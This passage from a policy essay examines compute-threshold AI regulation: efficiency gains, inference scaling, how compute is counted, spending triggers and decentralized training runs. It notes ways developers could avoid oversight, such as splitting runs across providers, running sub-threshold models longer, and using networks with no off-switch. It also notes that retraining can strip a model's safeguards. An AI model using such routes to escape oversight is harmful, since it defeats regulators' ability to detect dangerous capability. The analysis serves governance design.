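Her examples compare parameters, but compute also depends on the amount of training text. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 22 times as much text as a 180-billion-parameter one would take about as much compute. So we can't tell from the examples how much compute the smaller models saved. Her broader point, that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for a fixed number, looks right if Ho and colleagues' central estimate is even roughly correct.

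Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure risk well. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and examine the model more closely, and the results would help decide which precautions the model needs. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a fuller assessment.

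A compute threshold works well as a first filter for models above it. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer fills in a form and perhaps runs some unnecessary tests. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because it never reaches the second stage, where the mistake could be corrected. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility that such a model could become dangerous only when its owner spends far more compute on running it. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months.

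The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its training data and number of users, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

### First arrivals and followers

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that spend the most, gets more performance for the same money. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs. Together, the effects imply that big spenders usually reach a new capability first and have advanced further by the time smaller ones reach it.

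A threshold affects the two groups very differently. Suppose a leading company first reaches some capability with a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its largest run then grows fourfold a year, the historical trend, while the compute needed for the original capability falls by a factor of six each year.

| Time since the first run | Leader's largest run | Compute a follower needs to match the first run |
|---|---|---|
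| At the start | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 year | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 years | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

Under a threshold of 10^26, the leader has to report every one of these runs, but a follower has to report only if it catches up within about five months. Close rivals might manage that. When Ho and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, and the frontier was moving by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was roughly four months behind the first. Companies a year or more behind would not have to report unless they did a larger run than they needed to.

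This is fairly good news for a government worried about takeoff. The company most likely to automate AI research first already spends enormous sums on compute, so it would almost certainly be on the list. Pilz and colleagues likewise think that oversight of the largest spenders can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". They care about the interval between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to careless or malicious people, because society can use that time to prepare defenses. A government could learn from a report on the leader that this interval had begun, provided the report described what the model can do.

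All of this assumes that everyone can use new methods at about the same time. Leading companies employ many of the best researchers and may keep their discoveries secret, which would widen their lead. A small laboratory could also find a much better method and keep it secret. It might then reach a dangerous capability before anyone else on a run far below the threshold, and a list of large runs would give no warning.

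Leaders can lose their advantage sooner if they publish a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware to run the model can then use its capabilities without training a comparable one. If open-weight models trail the leaders by less than 15 months, they spread a capability before a sixfold yearly efficiency gain has cut its training cost tenfold. Training reports don't cover the people who download such a model, and nobody can recall the copies. But the release is public, so officials don't need a report to learn about it, and advance notice of the original training run might have given them some months to prepare.

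### Raising, lowering or leaving the threshold

As training methods improve, a regulator has reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. Lowering it would keep it matched to the same level of capability. But each year it would also cover smaller companies, and eventually universities. Heim and Koessler point out that the burden on them, and on the officials who read their reports, is a reason to raise the threshold instead. Cheaper chips add to that burden without making a training run of a given size any more dangerous.

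A regulator could also tie the threshold to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold one-tenth the size of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. That would keep the workload stable, at the price of losing sight of followers sooner. If the threshold rises fourfold a year while the compute a follower needs falls sixfold, the two move apart 24-fold a year. A capability that the leader reaches in the largest run would drop below the line after

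ln 10 ÷ ln 24 ≈ 0.72 years

or about nine months.

| Rule | Size of the list | How long followers stay visible if g is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10^26 FLOP | About 81 models by the end of 2028 | 5 months for a capability first reached at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 31 months for one first reached at 10^28 |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | 9 months |
| Fall sixfold a year | Longest of the three | Indefinitely, if officials can enforce it |

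A fixed threshold works better here than its critics suggest. As leaders' runs grow, each new capability first appears further above the threshold, so followers take longer to reach it with a run below the threshold. More runs have to be reported too, but a notice takes little work to file and costs fairly little to store. Heim and Koessler suggest that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so a government could leave the reporting threshold at 10^26 for a few years and use a second threshold, tied to the largest run, to choose models for expensive tests. Lowering the reporting threshold every year makes more sense for a government that wants to be able to ban dangerous training, which is the aim of *The Closing Window*. That government would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

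Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a set percentile of the models released, and an index of risk that combines compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, also recommends thresholds that change over time. A percentile threshold makes advance notice difficult because a company planning a run in March can't know where that year's cutoff will be in December, so the regulator would have to use the previous year's models. A risk index that included test results couldn't be calculated until the model existed. Companies can already adjust compute for better methods, a measure called effective compute, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreed way to calculate it.

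The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when advances such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary to reflect the state of the art. Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for doing this and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Biden's 2023 order left updates to the Commerce Department. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to consider an update at least every couple of months.

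The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, but the provision does not let the Under Secretary lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and decide "whether an increase is warranted". Yet the bill also says that the threshold should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. If g is 6, the compute needed for a given capability falls 36-fold in two years. An Under Secretary who concluded that dangerous models now needed only 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have to ask Congress to change the law.

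A fast takeoff would make this worse. If algorithmic progress ran at three times its usual pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 5 months instead of 15. At ten times the usual pace, it would take less than 7 weeks. Ho and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could reveal such a change. In their simulations, they usually detected a doubling in the pace of capability gains within two or three months, but they raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases where nothing had changed. The method is too unreliable to move a threshold automatically, though a detection could be a good reason to hold a review early. Under the July text, that review could still only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged.

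## When capability comes from inference and reinforcement learning

A regulator that adjusted its compute threshold for every improvement in training methods could still misjudge a model, because developers now also make models more capable by spending compute outside the main training run. Caputo (2025) points out that when pre-training took most of the compute, governments could roughly predict a new model's capabilities from its inputs.

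A model can now reason at length before it answers. Its training compute stays the same whether it works on a problem for a second or an hour, but its answers may be much better after an hour. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a counterpart with extra training in reasoning and more time to think. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest part of a mathematics test. The extra compute was small compared with pre-training. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from the additional training and how much from the longer thinking.

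Reinforcement learning also adds compute that the usual formula misses, because the model may generate several answers for each one it trains on. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model generates four equally long answers and trains on only one, the total for each token it trains on is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 under the usual formula.

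The company can also use the same answers to train a different model, which is called distillation. A small model's training run can then use little compute, even though the model benefits from all the compute the company used on a larger one.

### Ord's argument

In February 2025, Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference could break the whole approach of governing AI through training thresholds. The consequences depend on whether a company uses the extra inference to answer customers' questions with a finished model or to build a better model inside the laboratory.

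For finished models, Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The rule itself gives 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26. A company would therefore have a model that performed like one trained with well over the American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though its training run used only a hundredth of that amount and would not have to be reported.

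Ord considers adding inference to the threshold but sees a serious problem. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used the model, so the same model could go from exempt to covered within a day. He suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He admits this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

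High inference compute needs would make a takeoff easier to handle in some ways. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the company can run only 1 percent as many. The first systems to match human workers might also cost more than the workers, which would give officials and safety researchers some time to study the systems before they spread.

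Inference inside the laboratory could have the opposite effect. Ord's model for this is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It used its neural network to search thousands of possible continuations, which produced better moves than the network could choose alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. Within 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had defeated a world champion. After 40 days, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

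If a similar loop worked for language models, it could produce rapid improvements without a new pre-training run for each one. Ord doesn't claim it will work. It might stop improving early, take too long per round, or succeed only in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that such a loop is possible, but Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so the result only weakly supports the idea that a loop would improve general reasoning.

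The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, makes a milder version of the argument. Its *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* predicts that inference will "complicate" the use of compute thresholds, whereas Ord's essay used the word "breaking".

### Why a strong base model still matters

Longer reasoning helps only if the model can make use of it. Ord acknowledged that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, and that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. He thought laboratories were quickly raising this limit, noting that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

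The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested Ord's argument against performance data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper reports that returns to inference diminish, and that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens in every release period examined. At any given inference budget, models with more training compute score higher. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. This is the same exchange rate as Ord's, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7. The table shows what this rate implies, ignoring the point at which performance levels off.

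| Training compute of the smaller model | Extra inference needed to match 10^26 FLOP | Extra inference needed to match 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 27 times | 720 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 720 times | 19,000 times |

MIRI concludes that inference does not make training thresholds entirely ineffective, because the best performance still requires both training and inference compute. MIRI has an interest in this conclusion because its researchers have proposed international limits on AI that rely on such thresholds. But the conclusion fits Epoch AI's view that reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained model, and that once a developer has one, using more compute for reasoning training brings much higher returns than using it for more pre-training.

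This reply is convincing about who leads the field but less reassuring about a model just below the threshold, which might need only a few dozen times more inference to match one above it. Whether that much inference would be visible depends on how many tasks the model does. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

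A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference, an answer takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which a server with eight H100s running at 40 percent of top speed could do in about ten minutes. That would use too little electricity to be noticed on a bill. A malicious user who needs a handful of very good answers could get them without a large cluster, provided the model could use that much inference. A company that wanted a million such answers a day, perhaps to speed up its research, would need about 58,000 H100s. *The Closing Window* is probably right about a takeoff, which would take a vast amount of AI work, but its point gives little reassurance about a single dangerous use.

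### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example of how ranking models by training compute can mislead. Each new numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, yet it performed better on many useful tasks.

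Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to a change in what OpenAI chose to scale. Most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reasoning methods made post-training far more productive, so developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods gives the same overall performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them.

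At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the first of these models would take 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP and the second 3.1 × 10^25. The two would be equally capable, and both would cross the EU threshold, but only the first would cross the American one. These round numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI has not confirmed Epoch AI's account of either model.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because that would have taken more experiments, more high-quality training problems and more time than it could spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding. GPT-5 therefore looks like a temporary exception. Once a company knows how to scale the later stage of training, it has a reason to make every stage bigger. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

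A company can also economize in this way only for a limited time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning-related post-training compute tenfold every four months. If this compute started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and any further tripling would add heavily to the total budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in July 2025 that industry guesses put it at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, so the growth had either been slower than the estimate or was not yet visible to outsiders.

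Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference. Officials who received only a list of final runs would have missed most of that compute. There seems to be no comparable public breakdown for 2026, and in August Fist and colleagues were still asking companies to publish one.

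### How inference reaches 10^26 FLOP without a reportable run

A million long answers a day from the 100-billion-parameter model come to 10^13 tokens. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the daily total is

(2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate, the company uses 10^26 FLOP in 50 days, as much compute as a reportable training run. But it has nothing to report under a training threshold, because it hasn't changed any parameters.

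The estimate is too low for very long reasoning. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add a second term for the work of looking back over earlier text:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × earlier tokens

Suppose the model has 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000. After 100,000 tokens, the second term is also 2 × 10^11, so each new token takes twice as much compute as the simple rule predicts. If every token took that much, the company would reach 10^26 FLOP in 25 days. To count inference compute, a regulator would need to know how long the answers were as well as how many tokens the model generated.

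Most inference on this scale is harmless. If the model wrote ordinary 1,000-token answers, 10^13 tokens would be 10 billion answers a day, which is what a very popular chatbot might produce. If companies had to report every 10^26 FLOP of inference, those with many customers would therefore file a steady stream of notices, and the total wouldn't show whether the compute had produced 10 billion simple answers or a million pieces of difficult research.

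How the company later uses the text may also affect the legal compute total. EU guidance would add the compute to the next model's total if the company generated the answers privately to train that model. It is less clear whether the compute counts if the company generated the answers for customers and later trained on a selection of them.

### What should count toward the total

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how to add up the compute behind a model that may pose systemic risk. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have found the best 10 without generating the others.

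The guidelines exclude safety tests, experiments that are useful only for what they teach human researchers, publicly available synthetic data, and the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. Developers may choose their own estimation method as long as they expect the result to be accurate to within 30 percent.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count much more, including everything a developer spends on a project, such as training a teacher model and pursuing versions it later abandons. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek-V3 learned from. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that companies have no reason to skip safety tests. They would also usually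 exempt free resources from other developers.

An invented project shows how much the rules matter.

| Activity | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Pre-training only | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including practice answers | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
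| Training the teacher model | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Failed experiments within the project | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 18 | 5 | 8 | 18 |

This project exceeds 10^26 FLOP only under the broadest count. The largest total is 3.6 times the smallest, so the Commission's 30 percent margin seems minor by comparison.

The broad count is harder to manipulate but also harder to predict. A developer can plan a pre-training run to within a few weeks, but cannot plan the number of failures. Companies also use the same experiments for several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that it will sometimes be unclear which project a piece of research belongs to. They would require an itemized report that auditors could check, with reasons for each exemption. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving abandoned versions out of the count, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

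The EU's approach is probably the better compromise for advance notice. A teacher model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would need its own report anyway under a law that covers unreleased models. The itemized report is worth adopting whichever compute the threshold counts, because officials could recalculate the total if they later changed what it includes.

### Repairing the trigger

Counting more kinds of compute fixes the problem with reinforcement learning and, if the count includes teacher models, with distillation. A separate threshold for post-training would help when a developer starts from someone else's finished model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, and one of those would ban total training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. But neither remedy covers a finished model that runs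 for longer.

Requiring companies to report clusters regardless of what they run, as the second trigger in Biden's 2023 order did, avoids having to decide what counts as training, but the threshold is hard to set. The company in the inference example would need 58,000 H100s if they ran at 40 percent of top speed. Their combined peak would be about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, below the order's threshold of 10^20. If the chips reached only 10 percent of top speed, the company would need about 230,000, and a single site holding them would have been reportable. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would license or monitor clusters from 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly 100 or 1,000 H100s, and another would start at 16 H100s. Those low limits suit agreements that ban some training, but they would overwhelm a small reporting office. Inference is also easier than training to divide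 among sites, so a company could serve the same users from several smaller sites that each fall below the threshold.

A cluster report shows computing capacity, but officials would need evidence from inference itself to know what a model was doing with that capacity. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, though a product built for customers may not be reliable enough for a regulator. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second person checked seven of them, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

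The ratings are much worse when somebody is trying to cheat. The tools that are ready work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None is adequate against a state running its own models, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards. The ratings also cover only commercial services, not people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Checking customers is more complicated for inference than for training. A training customer usually rents many chips for weeks, while an inference provider receives many small, often automated requests, and inspecting them reveals what ordinary users are asking. This is a reason for compute reporting to ask companies for totals by purpose rather than give the government access to individual conversations.

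Ball and Ramakrishnan would identify developers by spending instead. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's spending on research compute alone would easily qualify it, even if none of its training runs looked unusual. The $22 million final run in the GPT-5 illustration would be about 0.25 percent of a $9 billion research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention systems that combine dozens or hundreds of small models, each of which could fall below a training threshold.

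Spending thresholds also have accounting problems. Under the sample law, a company that spent $900 million on research and $5 billion on running models would not be covered. Lawmakers could fix this with an alternative test based on total compute spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach allows. An investor could also make a laboratory's spending look smaller by providing chips at a discount. Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute partly because avoiding both is harder.

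| Case | More kinds of compute | Cluster reports | Spending above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory runs a sub-threshold model for longer | Only if inference counts | Yes, at a large enough site | Yes |
| Leading laboratory does a long reinforcement-learning run | Yes, if the total is high enough | Yes, at a large enough site | Yes |
| Smaller company trains on a stronger model's answers | Perhaps, if the teacher counts | Only at a large site | No |
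| Smaller company runs a downloaded model on rented chips | No | Shows the site, not the customer | No |

The spending trigger is the best way for a government mainly worried about takeoff to decide who must report, because the companies most likely to automate AI research already spend far more than $1 billion. Those companies could report their large clusters and how they divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference. A training threshold would still be useful as a second trigger for companies that spend less. None of these rules would cover the smaller company running a downloaded model unless its cloud provider noticed the unusual use and told the government.

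## Training spread across many sites

A duty to report large clusters works best when each run happens in one place, but developers can now train a single model across several sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish a company that links its own data centers from a network of independent participants who contribute hardware over the internet. They call only the network "decentralized", though other writers use the word for both. The distinction matters because the network, unlike the company's data centers, may have nobody in charge.

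### One company, several data centers

Companies split training runs across sites mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to one customer, and large grid connections take years to arrange. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, but neither company has published the distances between them. In a test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site.

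Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data, and the sites combine their results before starting the next batch. A batch takes almost five seconds and combining the results takes about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs. The run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute behind Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest run so far.

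Epoch AI expects companies to prefer training on a single campus as long as they can get enough power there, because long-distance links can fail and make the engineering harder. It expects them to spread training across multiple sites above about 10 gigawatts. Microsoft already plans to link large data centers in different regions for training.

Officials would still know who was training, since one company controls all the sites. But the training would happen in several places, so a law has to count the hardware at all of them together. The 2023 executive order counted only machines in a single data center toward its cluster threshold. Four linked sites with a peak of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second each would have fallen below that threshold, although together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The developer would still have had to report the training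 run itself.

Even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's example has about six times the order's threshold, so the owner would have had to report them all. But separate reports wouldn't have shown that the sites could train one model together. A reporting law could fix this by counting linked data centers as one, as the November 2026 export rule does, and by requiring owners to say which sites they have linked. If the sites were in different countries, the governments would also have to share their reports.

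### How training works over slow connections

Independent participants don't have dedicated fiber between them. In ordinary training, the chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about 5,000 years if the participants exchanged every update over typical home connections.

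Low-communication training avoids this by letting copies of the model train separately for a while. Each round has four steps:

1. All participants start with the same parameters.
2. Each participant trains its copy on different data, adjusting the parameters many times without contacting anyone.
3. Each participant works out how far its parameters have moved and shares a compressed record of the changes.
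4. All participants apply the average change, so their copies match again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and training moves it to 0.90 in one copy and 0.96 in another. The average change is −0.07, so both copies start the next round at 0.93.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, making 30 adjustments, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes. The software divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each. A change took 2 bits and its position in the block took 12. Compared with sending every change as a 32-bit number, this reduced the data by a factor of

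(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

A full set of changes to 72 billion parameters would fill 288 gigabytes, but the compressed version filled about 2 gigabytes. Participants saved the changes they hadn't sent and added them to later rounds, so the compression lost little information.

The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart as they train. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single-site run to produce an equally good model.

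Participants in a training run spread across many sites can be anywhere with a good internet connection, so the run does not need one huge building that is easy to find.

### The largest decentralized runs

The usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives the compute for each of these runs. Lidin and colleagues list the sizes of the first three, and Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the fourth in *Agora*. Epoch AI compares its 10-gigawatt example with Grok 4, which it puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

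| Run | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4 used this many times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 8,300 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 19,000 |

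Even Covenant-72B, the largest of the four, used only about a twentieth of the compute set by the EU's threshold and less than 1 percent of that set by the American one. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, usually with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, so the run used about 160 chips at a time. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but it did worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* describes it as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

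In a rival claim to the record, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections in July 2025. That run would have needed about 740 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute, so the parameter count alone doesn't show which run used more. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much bigger model on the network that Covenant AI had used, but there seems to be no published result.

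The easiest part of training to spread out is generating answers for reinforcement learning, which machines can do separately. More than 800 machines helped train one of Prime Intellect's later models, the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2, by reinforcement learning, and generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the reason is unclear. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

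### Can decentralized runs catch up?

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, a 1,000-fold gap would close in

ln 1,000 ÷ ln (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, but it doubts that networks can gather enough hardware to keep growing so fast. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The hardware behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center that could do a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run.

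From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It says this would allow three to six more years of rapid growth, but at 20-fold a year the runs would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Even after 5,000-fold growth, the largest decentralized run would use around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, while frontier runs growing fivefold a year would by then be approaching 5 × 10^28. Epoch AI's forecast that decentralized runs won't catch up this decade therefore looks sound.

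Recent growth in multi-site training compute has also been slower than the long-run average. Prime Intellect published its report on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant-72B followed 15 months later with eight times the compute. That is an increase of about fivefold a year, no faster than the growth in compute for frontier models. Two runs are limited evidence, but no larger completed run with a published token count seems to have appeared since.

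A network could still matter without catching up with the frontier. If better methods cut the compute needed for a capability sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. A run the size of Covenant-72B could then reach it, if training in separate places didn't waste too much compute. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators can't control models below a certain size through large data centers, because decentralized projects can train them.

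### Who answers for a network

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B. Participants registered on the Bittensor blockchain, a shared public ledger, and a program called a validator scored their contributions and chose which to use. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants, but they can't give an exact number because registrations can change hands. If a law applies to "the developer", that might be Covenant AI, the people who run Bittensor, or all the participants together.

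Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and alleged that one of the network's co-founders still had authority over a supposedly decentralized system, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). If the allegation is true, officials would have someone to contact about a training run on the network even after the run's developer had left; otherwise, they might have no one.

Pluralis-8B spread the work even more widely. Its developers divided the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one, so no contributor had the complete model. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, an average of more than one change an hour. A list of locations would have quickly gone out of date. Splitting the model this way achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized run.

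Yet a gatekeeper service decided which machines could join the Pluralis-8B run. Pluralis also ran services that monitored the run and saved its progress, so officials could have contacted the company. Kryś and colleagues observed in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized, although some developers were aiming for it. Covenant-72B's validator and Pluralis-8B's gatekeeper suggest that the leading projects were still not fully decentralized in 2026.

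A training run on a fully decentralized network would be much harder to stop. The machines would coordinate directly and replace any that failed, so an emergency order to one company would not end the run. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem. The run would be easier to observe than to stop, as long as the network recruited openly. Covenant-72B used a public blockchain and Pluralis-8B has a public dashboard, so a government could learn more about either run than about most runs inside a closed laboratory.

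A developer could also use low-communication training privately. Kryś and colleagues warn that someone could divide a run among several cloud providers to avoid detection, and that the providers would have trouble noticing unless they shared information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that distributed training can weaken rules that rely on registering large clusters, but that the cost of training this way rises steeply as runs approach frontier scale.

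Ansari thinks frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if these methods keep scaling. He also describes Mueller's more radical objection that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That may be true for a government that wants to find every run. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, and that the largest companies can adopt any useful new method too. They expect those companies to keep the lead.

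A government worried mainly about takeoff can therefore concentrate on large companies and their linked sites. It would have to register individual eight-chip servers to find a run like Covenant-72B from its hardware, and home computers to find one like Pluralis-8B. Registering these machines would be expensive and intrusive, and would burden projects that Kryś and colleagues think could help prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

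## What visibility is worth if takeoff happens inside one laboratory

A government that focuses on the largest AI companies will know where most of the important hardware is. It could still miss a takeoff, because a company can speed up its own research using chips it has already reported.

### A takeoff on existing hardware

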